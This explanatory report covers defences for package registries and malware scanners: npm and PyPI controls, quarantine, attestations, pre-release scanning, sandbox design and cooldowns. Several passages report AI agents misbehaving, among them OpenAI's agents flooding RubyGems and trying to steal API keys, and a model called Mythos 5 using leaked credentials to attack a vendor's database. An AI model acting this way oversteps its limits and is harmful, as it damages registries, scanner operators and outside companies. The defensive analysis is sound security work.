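According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw applied only until the first successful release from the repository, after which npm tied the package to the permanent number. The vulnerable packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up Trusted Publishing but had not yet used it from that repository.

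Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026 and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it heard nothing after 8 July, despite six more messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new configuration would expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer had published with it. The fix leaves an attacker much less time to claim an abandoned name. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older configurations to permanent numbers, though this matters less if the first release had already done so. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

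### Quarantine and trusted reporters

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malicious projects mainly by deleting them, which they could rarely undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the alternative they began using that August. Quarantine removes a project from the index that installers use and prevents its owner from changing it. An administrator can later restore the project or delete it.

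By the end of December 2024, PyPI's administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had scrambled some of the code, which the rules forbid, and corrected this when asked. That error rate is very low, but people chose each project to quarantine, so it doesn't predict how often an automatic system would be wrong.

PyPI had only one full-time security employee and wanted suspect projects blocked at night and at weekends too. It proposed quarantining projects automatically after two reports from trusted researchers, or one from a trusted researcher and one from an ordinary user. It may have changed these numbers since. Requiring more than one report prevents a single mistaken or malicious reporter from blocking a project, although two scanners that look for the same features can make the same mistake.

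Quarantine clearly helped in July 2026, when PyPI blocked mlflow-ui within about 18 minutes. But PyPI can quarantine a package only after it is published, so quarantine couldn't prevent the 15 known runs. Many reports take longer to resolve. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66 percent of them within four hours.

The 2024 design also blocks every version of a project. That is harmless for a new malicious package, which usually has one version, but quarantining a popular project can break the builds of people who use its safe older releases.

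### What attestations prove

PyPI added provenance attestations in November 2024, and npm creates them automatically when a project uses Trusted Publishing. PyPI (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attestation. One confirms that a file came through a Trusted Publisher, and the other links the file to the exact source code, build service and instructions that produced it.

Neither kind shows that the code is safe. The worm of August 2026 had valid provenance, and so did another compromised npm package the following month, according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026). Bloom's test of the identity flaw also produced a valid attestation, which correctly named the attacker's repository. An AI agent could get a valid attestation for a new package by creating its own repository and publishing from there.

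Attestations are more useful for spotting a change in provenance. In November 2026 PyPI added a security tab to each project's page, which warns visitors if a release's provenance is incomplete, inconsistent or different from that of earlier releases. A new package such as mlflow-ui has no history to compare against. PyPI also stresses that a missing attestation doesn't make a package malicious, since many older projects have never produced one.

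The warnings don't slow anyone down, but they help only people who look at the page. A build server installs packages automatically, without loading the page.

### Human approval before release

In May 2026 npm made staged publishing generally available. A build server can upload a new version to a queue, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). A maintainer can also block the build server from publishing any other way.

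Staged publishing could have stopped the Shai-Hulud worm at Postman in November 2025. If staging had been the only permitted way to publish, the infected releases would have waited in the queue until staff noticed them. But staged publishing is optional, and it works only if the approver's credentials are safe. It also wouldn't stop an agent that publishes its own package, because the agent could approve the release itself.

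The drawback is that a person must be available for every release, including urgent fixes. PyPI had no equivalent in July 2026, when a proposal for staged previews had not yet been standardised.

### Turning off install scripts

Version 12 of npm's installer, released on 8 July 2026, turns off dependencies' install scripts by default. This would have disrupted the second Shai-Hulud worm, which almost always started during installation. It would not stop a worm that runs only when a program imports the package, but such a worm would have fewer chances to run on a build server, which may install many packages that it never imports.

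Packages that need a script, for example to download a file for a particular operating system, may not work until someone allows the script to run. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, also expects honest authors to start downloading what they need indirectly. Scanners treat indirect downloads as a sign of malware, so the new default could make harmless packages look more suspicious.

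The change doesn't affect Python or Ruby packages, which can still run code during installation, as mlflow-ui did.

### Why registries rarely block automatically

A registry could scan every upload and reject whatever looks malicious. PyPI introduced a scanner in February 2020 but disabled it about two years later because it raised too many false alarms. To find out what had gone wrong, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two members of PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher, then tested PyPI's scanner and two other tools on 168 malicious packages and more than 2,400 presumably harmless ones. They reported the work in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, an early version of their 2023 conference paper *Bad Snakes*.

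The tools could examine either setup.py alone or every Python file in a package. The table shows the share of packages they flagged, using 986 randomly chosen packages for the harmless group:

| Tool | Malicious, setup.py only | Harmless, setup.py only | Malicious, all files | Harmless, all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's malware checks | 58.9% | 14.9% | 85.7% | 67.8% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | 50.6% | 33.1% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
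| Bandit4Mal | 66.7% | 70.2% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

When set to read every file, all three tools flagged popular harmless packages more often than malicious ones. Popular packages contain more code, which gives a scanner more chances to find something that looks suspicious. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package reduced the false alarms but made the tools miss much more malware.

The tools mostly searched for suspicious patterns, and newer scanners may do far better. But even a very accurate scanner can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, because most uploads are harmless. In 2022 PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week and removed about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend around 20 minutes a week on malware reports, enough to review about 20 at roughly a minute each.

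Suppose a scanner detects all 20 malicious releases, which is better than any of the tested tools managed. The false alarm rate is the share of the other 19,980 releases that it flags by mistake:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per week | Share of alerts that are real | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,997 | 0.7% | 50 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 9% | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 20 | 50% | 40 minutes |
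| 0.01% | 2 | 91% | 22 minutes |

At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, ten out of eleven alerts would be wrong. Even at 0.01 percent, the reviews would take slightly longer than the available 20 minutes. The maintainers considered that rate too high. If the scanner blocked packages without review, it would stop about 100 legitimate releases a year, and each publisher would need a way to appeal.

The maintainers also ruled out running uploads on PyPI's own machines, because they would have had to build and maintain a secure sandbox. They left the scanning to outside companies, which could tolerate more false alarms and gained publicity from what they found. This saved PyPI a lot of work, but it meant that several companies, with different standards of isolation, might each run the same malicious package.

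### What a flood of agents' packages does to the calculation

AI agents can change both the number of alerts and the share that are real. Take the scanner with a 1 percent false alarm rate again, and add either 2,000 malicious packages, roughly the number that Kitts and colleagues counted on RubyGems, or 20,000 harmless ones:

| Uploads in one week | Alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
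| Usual 20,000 | 220 | 9% | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Usual number plus 2,000 malicious | 2,220 | 91% | 37 hours |
| Usual number plus 20,000 harmless | 420 | 5% | 7 hours |

In the malicious flood, almost every alert is correct, but reviewers have ten times as much work. They can save time by grouping packages that share code or come from related accounts, then removing each group at once.

The flood of harmless packages is harder to deal with because there is nothing to remove. It doubles the number of false alarms and makes the 20 dangerous packages harder to find. Limits on accounts and uploads would help in both cases without requiring the registry to judge what a package does. They would also restrict honest publishers with many packages, who may need an exemption.

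### npm's scan before release

npm already scanned every version in early 2026, but a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. GitHub explained that npm received over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious, and that a false alarm rate of just 1 percent would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

In July, npm began scanning packages before release rather than after. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now publishes a package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The scan usually takes about five minutes, but can take 15 or more at busy times. Publishers can appeal against a block. If a security tool resembles malware, its makers must declare this in the package and include a file explaining the tool's legitimate use.

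If the scan catches a malicious package, no outside machine can install it, including security vendors' scanners. A similar check on PyPI might have caught mlflow-ui, which collected environment variables and sent them to a public website without much disguise. Such a check might also have caught the infected Postman releases on npm, because part of the worm's code was already known.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts that it will stop careful attackers. It expects npm to miss packages that download harmful code later or wait before acting, because five minutes leaves little time to run a package and watch it. It also argues that npm must now be blocking packages automatically, since people couldn't review hundreds of detections a day that quickly. But the five minutes may apply only to packages that pass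 the scan, and suspicious ones could be held longer for a reviewer.

GitHub hasn't published the scan's false alarm rate or detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. The declaration for security tools mainly burdens honest publishers, because attackers won't make one. OpenSourceMalware notes that npm hasn't said whether the rule covers harmless tests of dependency confusion like Birsan's, which researchers publish every day.

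Since September, maintainers who use staged publishing have had to wait for the scan to finish before approving a version, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

### The three registries by December 2026

By December 2026, npm had the strictest controls before release and during installation, while PyPI relied more on reports after publication:

| Control | PyPI | npm | RubyGems |
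|---|---|---|---|
| Account protection | Rejects disposable email addresses | Temporarily restricts important accounts after certain changes | Tightened sign-up limits after the May flood |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check before release | None announced | Malware scan, with optional human approval | None during the May flood |
| Response to suspect packages | Quarantine, sometimes automatic | Holds, blocks or removes them | Removes them, often after its own systems detect them |
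| Package code during installation | Can run from source distributions | Off by default for dependencies in version 12 | Runs for gems with extensions |

### Open publishing or delay

Immediate publication lets maintainers release a security fix as soon as it is ready and lets a beginner share a first package without permission. Most uploads are harmless, so delaying every upload would mainly affect honest publishers. In 2022, PyPI's maintainers thought any check that held up publication would have to finish within seconds, because users expected new packages to be available at once. npm's five-minute scan suggests that a large registry can now make users wait a few minutes.

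The case for a longer delay is that the worst damage often happens within hours. PyPI quarantined telnyx in under four hours, after trusted researchers reported it. If PyPI had held the release for four hours and let those researchers examine it, probably nobody else would have installed it.

A delay might not have protected litellm's users. The reports PyPI received came from users, who might not have noticed anything if they couldn't install the package. A delay helps only if someone checks the package for malware before it ends.

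A hold might not have reduced the reach of mlflow-ui either. If researchers had access to the package during the hold, their scanners would probably still have run it, and one would still have leaked its credentials. If nobody outside PyPI had access, PyPI would have had to do the scanning itself.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether delays or signed releases offer better protection. Signing adds almost no waiting time and can reveal a release from an unexpected source. A delay gives researchers a chance to find malware even when it came from the expected source, as it did with the August worm.

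A registry could combine the two by holding only releases that look riskier, such as new projects or versions that lack their usual provenance. Most updates would not be delayed, but an attacker who controlled a project's normal release process would avoid the hold. The registry would also need a fast route for security fixes, which attackers would try to use too.

### Reserving missing names

Dependency confusion and package hallucination both rely on names that people or machines request but nobody has registered. A registry receives those failed requests, so it could stop strangers from claiming the most frequently requested names. Registries don't appear to do this systematically, although PyPI often prevents anyone from reusing the name of a malicious project it has deleted.

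PyPI's administrators learned of the suspicious inbox.ru accounts in July 2025 from a user whose AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended a project that didn't exist.

Reserving names could have blocked many of Birsan's packages if companies' servers had already been requesting those names from public registries. It probably wouldn't have blocked mlflow-ui, because the setup guide belonged to a fictional company and real machines may never have requested that name.

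Automatic reservations would also be easy to abuse. Someone could request thousands of attractive names to prevent others from using them, and a public list of reserved names would show attackers which mistakes are common. Honest developers may also want some of the names. A registry could instead manually review attempts to register frequently requested names. npm can already hold a name during such a review. When a maintainer stages a new package, npm publishes an empty placeholder and keeps the real contents private until someone approves them.

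### A reporting channel for AI developers

AI companies can report malicious packages like anyone else, but registries don't appear to have a dedicated channel for companies whose own agents have uploaded them. PyPI could adapt the reporting system it built for trusted researchers, which lets them attach a report to a project, release or file (PyPI, 2024). A company could list the accounts its agents opened, the packages they published and any credentials they received. The registry could act on such a report at once, because the company would have little reason to accuse itself falsely.

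A prompt report from OpenAI would have been most useful to RubyGems in May 2026. It could have explained the flood, stopped it at the source and revealed the attempt to steal API keys. Even after the researchers published their findings in September, RubyGems said it couldn't establish from its own evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*.

A report would have helped less with mlflow-ui, because PyPI had quarantined that package five days before Anthropic began its review. It could not have shortened the time users were exposed, but it could have corrected the public record weeks earlier and helped PyPI examine how the agent had opened its account.

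AI companies have started to support registry security in other ways. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) reports that Anthropic is funding a new security post for Python, and that the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI rose by 60 percent in a year. However, a reporting channel depends on companies monitoring their agents closely and admitting embarrassing mistakes quickly. It would also miss agents built on open-weight models, because anyone can run those models without the developer knowing what the agents upload.

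## What scanner operators and build pipelines can do

Registries block most malware only after some machines have run it, but the operators of those machines control what data the code can find and where it can send that data. A scanner's operator should assume every package is hostile, but Anthropic believes the scanner behind the July 2026 leak treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

### Setting up a safe test machine

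A safe scanner needs at least two machines. A controller downloads the packages and stores the results, and a test machine runs the packages. The test machine should have no way to log in to the controller or to anything else the operator owns. An operator can set it up in seven steps:

1. Start a fresh machine for each package, so that one package can't tamper with the next test. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, because containers share the core of their host's operating system.
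2. Leave no standing credentials on the machine, including in its template and environment variables. If the scanner needs a key to save its results, the controller can hold the key and collect the results instead.
3. Put the machine in a separate cloud account that contains nothing else of value.
4. Block the cloud's identity service. Many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address, and so can any program running on them. A machine with no stored passwords may therefore still give malware a working key.
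5. Control egress by blocking every outside address that the test doesn't need. The block must also cover name lookups, which Birsan's packages used to send out data in 2020.
6. Plant decoy credentials, which open nothing but alert the operator when someone tries to use them.
7. Destroy the machine after the test, along with anything the package left running.

The test should cover more than installation. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) describes a scanner from the Open Source Security Foundation that installs each package, imports it and executes its code inside nested containers. The scanner records the package's network connections, the files it opens and the commands it runs.

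Anthropic hasn't said where the leaked credentials were on the vendor's machine. The mlflow-ui package copied every environment variable and its second program searched for database passwords, so the machine probably stored them. On that assumption, two of the seven steps would have stopped the leak:

| Step | Would it have stopped the July leak? |
|---|---|
| Fresh machine | No, the code needed only one run |
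| No standing credentials | Yes |
| Separate cloud account | No, but it might have limited what the credentials opened |
| Blocked identity service | No, unless the credentials came from there |
| Egress control | Yes, if it blocked webhook.site |
| Decoy credentials | No, but they might have alerted the vendor |
| Destruction afterwards | No, the credentials had already left |

An operator should still take both effective steps, because either can fail. An engineer might add a key to the template by mistake, or the list of allowed addresses might include a service that accepts uploads.

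The vendor could also have protected its database by accepting connections only from its own servers. The model apparently connected over the internet, so this would have made the stolen credentials useless to it. The test machines would have to be excluded from the accepted servers, because the package's second program also attacked databases it could reach from the machine it was running on.

Decoys could have helped reveal the intrusion, which neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed. They also make a test machine look more like a real one. But Mythos 5 treated stolen credentials as progress, so a decoy might encourage a similar agent to keep attacking. The decoy should lead to a dead end that the operator monitors.

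Sharma's published rules for StepSecurity's scanner match parts of this design, including fresh machines without useful credentials. The company also destroys each machine afterwards and never runs tests on its production systems or employees' computers. It uses Harden-Runner, a monitor it sells, to record what the code does. Harden-Runner can block connections to unapproved addresses, but Sharma says only that it records connections during these tests. He published the rules the day after Anthropic disclosed the leak, in a post that also advertises the company's products. He doesn't cite an independent check of the rules.

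Isolation from an operator's internal systems and data protects the operator, but protecting outsiders also requires egress control, which restricts outbound connections. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, but this did not protect the companies that its models attacked over the open internet connection.

### How much internet access to allow

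Blocking a scanner's internet access stops malware from sending data out, but it can also hide part of what the malware does. Without a connection, a scanner would have seen mlflow-ui try to send data and download a second program, but not what that program did.

Scanners can often identify a malicious package from its attempted actions alone. *JavaSith* (2025) reports a test with an imitation of a malicious npm package that tried to download and run a program during installation. The sandbox stopped the program from running but recorded the attempt, and the tool correctly classified the package as malicious. Investigators need to know more, including what the downloaded program looked for, to tell victims which passwords to replace.

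Complete isolation works best when the sample contains everything it needs. *MalGEN* (2025), a study of artificially generated malware, ran its samples in sandboxes that had no network and were reset after each run. Those samples were self-contained, unlike mlflow-ui.

A simulated internet is a compromise in which fake services answer the malware's requests. *Towards Increasing Trust In Expert Evidence Derived From Malware Forensic Tools* (2020) recommends offering fake web, email and name lookup services. *A characterisation of system-wide propagation in the malware landscape* (2019) used INetSim, a popular program for this, to let malware connect to any address, but the malware received only the program's default content.

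With this setup, mlflow-ui would have downloaded a standard file instead of its second program and sent its stolen data to the fake server. According to OSV, the package had turned off the check that a server's security certificate is genuine, so the operator could have read everything it tried to send. Malware that checks certificates might not send anything. Malware could also detect the simulation by looking up a made-up address and getting an answer.

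Another method connects malware to the real internet only once. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) presents SaMOSA, a sandbox that can record the replies malware receives during a first run with full internet access. In later runs, SaMOSA cuts the connection and plays back the recorded replies, so researchers can repeat the test even after the attacker's server is gone. The first run still needs all the other precautions.

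The options would have given different results for mlflow-ui:

| Internet access | What the operator would have seen | What could have left the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both programs at work | Any data on the machine, and attacks on other systems |
| Filtered | The first program and its blocked connections | Data sent through an allowed service |
| Simulated | The first program and the data it tried to send | Nothing, if the isolation held |
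| Full once, then replayed | Both programs, as often as needed | The same as with full access, but only in the first run |

Filtering is difficult because a harmless service can carry stolen data. For example, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems to store council documents. A scanner that must fetch a package's dependencies should therefore use a proxy that allows downloads from the registry but not uploads.

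A scanner could sensibly run each package offline first. If the package tries to download a program, the controller can fetch the file without running it and pass it to the isolated test machine. This would probably have worked for mlflow-ui, whose code contained the second program's fixed address. It would work less well if the attacker's server sent harmless files to known scanners. The controller should also check the address before requesting it, because malware can hide stolen data in a web address.

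Malware may not show harmful behaviour during analysis, even with internet access. *DySec* (2025) notes that some malware waits until the analysis is over. Other malware checks its surroundings and stays inactive if they look like a test. *PyFEX* (2026) addresses this with forced execution, which runs parts of a program that its own conditions would normally skip. This can expose code hidden in the package, but not a program that the attacker's server never sent.

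### Running each package fewer times

Vendors could reduce a package's reach by sharing results, so that a few of them run it and the others rely on their findings. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) reports that PyPI receives more than 900 new projects a day. If 15 scanner hosts ran each project, there would be more than 13,500 runs a day, compared with more than 2,700 if three hosts did.

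The drawback is that a package would get fewer independent checks. The next table uses July's leak rate of one in 15 and assumes that each scanner detects 70 percent of malicious packages. The detection rate is invented, and the leak rate is very uncertain.

| Scanners that run the package | Chance that at least one leaks credentials | Chance that all of them miss the malware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 30% |
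| 3 | 19% | 3% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 64% | Almost zero |

On these assumptions, three scanners would catch nearly all the malware with less than a third of the leak risk of 15 scanners. Real scanners are less independent than assumed, so three similar ones could all miss the same package. An attacker would also have fewer test machines to study and evade, and one vendor's mistake could affect everyone who relied on its verdict.

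Some verdicts are already public or shared. VirusTotal collects verdicts from many antivirus programs on a single file. Nesbitt (2026), in *package manager trends*, reports that Composer, the PHP installer, now blocks by default any package on a list supplied by Aikido. The Python installer uv has an optional malware check, and npm can attach a verdict to a package's description. These systems protect people who install a package after someone has examined it, but they don't stop several vendors from running the package in the first few minutes after it is published, when each wants to be the first to report it.

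Vendors could instead share recordings of a test, including the replies from outside servers. Several teams could then judge the same evidence independently, or replay the test offline as SaMOSA does, without each running the malware on an internet-connected machine. But they would all depend on the first run, and would miss anything the malware does only in other environments. For important cases, a second connected run by an unrelated vendor would be a useful check.

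### Pinning build tools to exact code

Operators of build servers can't treat all the software they use as hostile, because the builds depend on it, but they can at least make sure that it doesn't change without warning. In its advice after the litellm attack, PyPI recommends referring to GitHub actions by commit hash instead of by tag. A commit hash is calculated from the contents and history of a project, so changed code has a different hash. The attackers who moved Trivy's tags in March 2026 could not have redirected a build that used the hash of an earlier commit.

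For packages, a lock file with hashes does the same job. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce one, because it records only names and versions. Installers have become stricter about hashes. According to Nesbitt, pnpm now stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its recorded hash, and it rejects certain lock file entries that have no hash. uv refuses sources that offer only MD5, an old type of hash for which attackers can create two different files with the same value.

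Pinning also protects against malware published after a review, which the review could not have found. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script listed a dependency without specifying a version. The script's author could publish a malicious version of the dependency after reviewers had approved the script, and the next run would download it even though the script had not changed.

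Pinning a tool to a hash guarantees that its code stays the same, but doesn't guarantee that the code is safe. Someone who pins a tool during an attack may pin the malicious version. A pinned action can also download another program that nobody has pinned. Pinned tools also go out of date, so a project needs a bot or a person to propose new hashes and someone to review them.

### Keeping publishing keys away from scanners

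The chain from Trivy to litellm depended on a scanner running where it could reach a publishing key. A project can avoid this by splitting its build into separate jobs. Suppose Harrow Freight, the imaginary haulage company, publishes a package for its customers. It could use three jobs, each on its own machine:

1. The first job runs the vulnerability scanner. It can read the source code but has no passwords and can't change anything.
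2. The second job builds the package and records the file's hash. It has no publishing key either.
3. The third job checks the hash, obtains a publishing token and uploads the file. It runs no scanners or other unnecessary tools.

If attackers tampered with the scanner, they could read the source code and falsify the scan's result, but they couldn't steal a key from that job. The jobs must not share a cache that the scanner can write to, because a tampered scanner could plant code there for the build job to run. The split doesn't protect the package from a malicious dependency in the second job. Such a dependency could alter the package before the hash was calculated, and the third job would then publish the altered package as usual.

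The publishing token should work for only one package. Postman's stolen token let the Shai-Hulud worm infect 17. The token should also expire quickly. Nesbitt reports that NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, has cut the maximum life of its keys from 365 days to 30. A 30-day limit would have disabled LiteLLM's exposed platform key more than three months before an attacker used it in October 2026. It would not have helped Postman, where the worm published its packages within 15 minutes. Trusted Publishing's short-lived tokens are safer in such cases.

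PyPI also suggests requiring a person to approve each release on GitHub. The build must not be able to access the approver's credentials. In LiteLLM's October attack, the build had access to the credentials that were stolen.

Restricting outbound connections may be easier on a build server than on a malware scanner, because a build usually contacts the same few addresses each time. Sharma recommends recording those addresses over several runs and then blocking all others. This could stop malware from sending data to an unfamiliar server, but it would not stop Shai-Hulud from posting stolen data on GitHub, which many builds need to contact.

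### Cooldowns

A cooldown keeps very new versions away from build servers and developers. In November 2025, the programmer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and proposed a delay of seven days. Eight of the ten had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). A shorter delay would stop many attacks, including those on litellm and telnyx in March 2026. Datadog Security Labs considers one day the minimum delay that would have blocked the malware in that month's compromise of the JavaScript package axios.

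Most major JavaScript, Python and Ruby installers now support cooldowns. Nesbitt's list, with later updates, gives this picture for autumn 2026:

| Software | Installer | Cooldown support |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | pnpm and Yarn | Since September 2025 |
| | Bun | Since October 2025 |
| | npm | Since February 2026 |
| | Deno | For updates |
| Python | uv | Since December 2025 for relative delays |
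| | pip | Fixed dates since January 2026, relative delays since version 26.1 |
| | Poetry | Since version 2.4.0 |
| Ruby | Bundler | Since June 2026 |
| | gem command | In a test version |
| Rust | Cargo | Experimental |
| Elixir | Hex | Since version 2.5 |
| Conda packages | Mamba | Since August 2026, but conda itself has only a proposal |
| Go, PHP, Dart and .NET | Standard installers | Under discussion |
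| Java and Swift | Maven, Gradle and Swift Package Manager | No plans found |

With a relative delay on new versions, such as seven days, the cutoff moves forward each day. A fixed cutoff date blocks only versions released after it, so someone has to keep changing it.

A tool may support a release delay without turning it on by default. pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default since version 11, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. Dependabot made a three-day cooldown its default in summer 2026. Before then, few projects had opted in. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, or about 9 percent, had adopted the cooldown by the end of April.

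Those early adopters mostly kept their settings simple. Among the project components that retained a cooldown, 97 percent had a general delay, and 64 percent of those delays were seven days. Each of the separate settings for major, minor and patch releases appeared in fewer than 10 percent. Warnings from security checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such tool, zizmor, recommends at least seven days by default, which may help explain why that delay was common. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that a good default is more useful than many detailed options.

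A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. One project in the study had misspelled the setting's name, so its four-day delay did nothing. Nesbitt reports that in another case an old version of pnpm ignored the setting, and that npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error on unrecognised settings. A cooldown set in one project's files doesn't protect a developer who installs a package elsewhere on the same computer.

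Dependabot can misjudge the age of a GitHub action because it uses the date of the underlying code change, not the release date. An action released yesterday from code written 100 days ago would pass a seven-day cooldown. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider distinguishes the Trivy attack from those on axios and litellm because the Trivy attackers moved existing version tags. A cooldown on updates would not have protected builds that used those tags, but a pinned hash would have.

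Waiting is dangerous when the new version fixes a serious flaw. Dependabot therefore skips the delay for security updates, and Hex lifts it when a project's current version has a known flaw. Readers of *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) disagreed about whether attackers could exploit such exceptions. One pointed out that anyone can report a flaw to make an update look urgent. Another replied that a public report would draw attention to the malicious release. Some thought most fixes can wait a few days. Others argued that fixes for internet-facing software can't, especially now that language models can quickly turn a published fix into an attack.

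### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

The main objection to cooldowns is that they seem to work only if someone else installs the malicious version first. If everyone waited seven days before installing a new release, nobody would install a malicious version during that time, and it might be just as dangerous on the eighth day. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson writes, "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first," and argues that people who wait treat everyone else as unpaid testers.

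Woodruff replies that security companies examine new releases at once because finding malware brings them business. In the Lobsters discussion posted by carlana, he says that scanning organisations detected the attacks on Trivy and litellm, and that timely discovery didn't require victims. The litellm attack supports him less clearly, because PyPI received its reports from users. The mlflow-ui package is better evidence, because a researcher reported it within 17 minutes even though its only known installations were apparently on security vendors' machines.

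However, that package was new, and its behaviour was barely hidden. Scanners may miss malware that stays inactive until a certain date or until it reaches a particular company. In such cases the first warning may come from a victim, and a longer delay would only postpone that warning. Woodruff accepts that some attacks will evade detection during a cooldown.

He also thinks some people will always install new versions immediately. For a popular package, even a small minority would be many people. If cooldowns had prevented 99 percent of the downloads of the malicious litellm versions, there would still have been about 1,200 in two and a half hours. A little-used package might have no early users, so its safety during the delay would depend almost entirely on scanners.

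Paterson would replace cooldowns with an upload queue, in which the registry holds every release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Users would not have to configure anything, and a project's maintainers would get a warning before an unauthorised release reached the public. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to introduce now that programmers expect immediate publication. An alternative Ruby registry, gem.coop, offers a voluntary version, where users who choose a special address receive new packages only after 48 hours.

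Neither approach would necessarily reduce the number of scanner runs. A cooldown has no effect on a scanner that needs to examine new packages immediately, and Paterson's queue would give scanners access before the public. Even if every developer's computer and build server had used a cooldown in July, mlflow-ui's known reach would still have been 15. If more users wait, scanners will make up a larger share of the machines that run new malware, so attackers will have more reason to design packages that steal from scanners.
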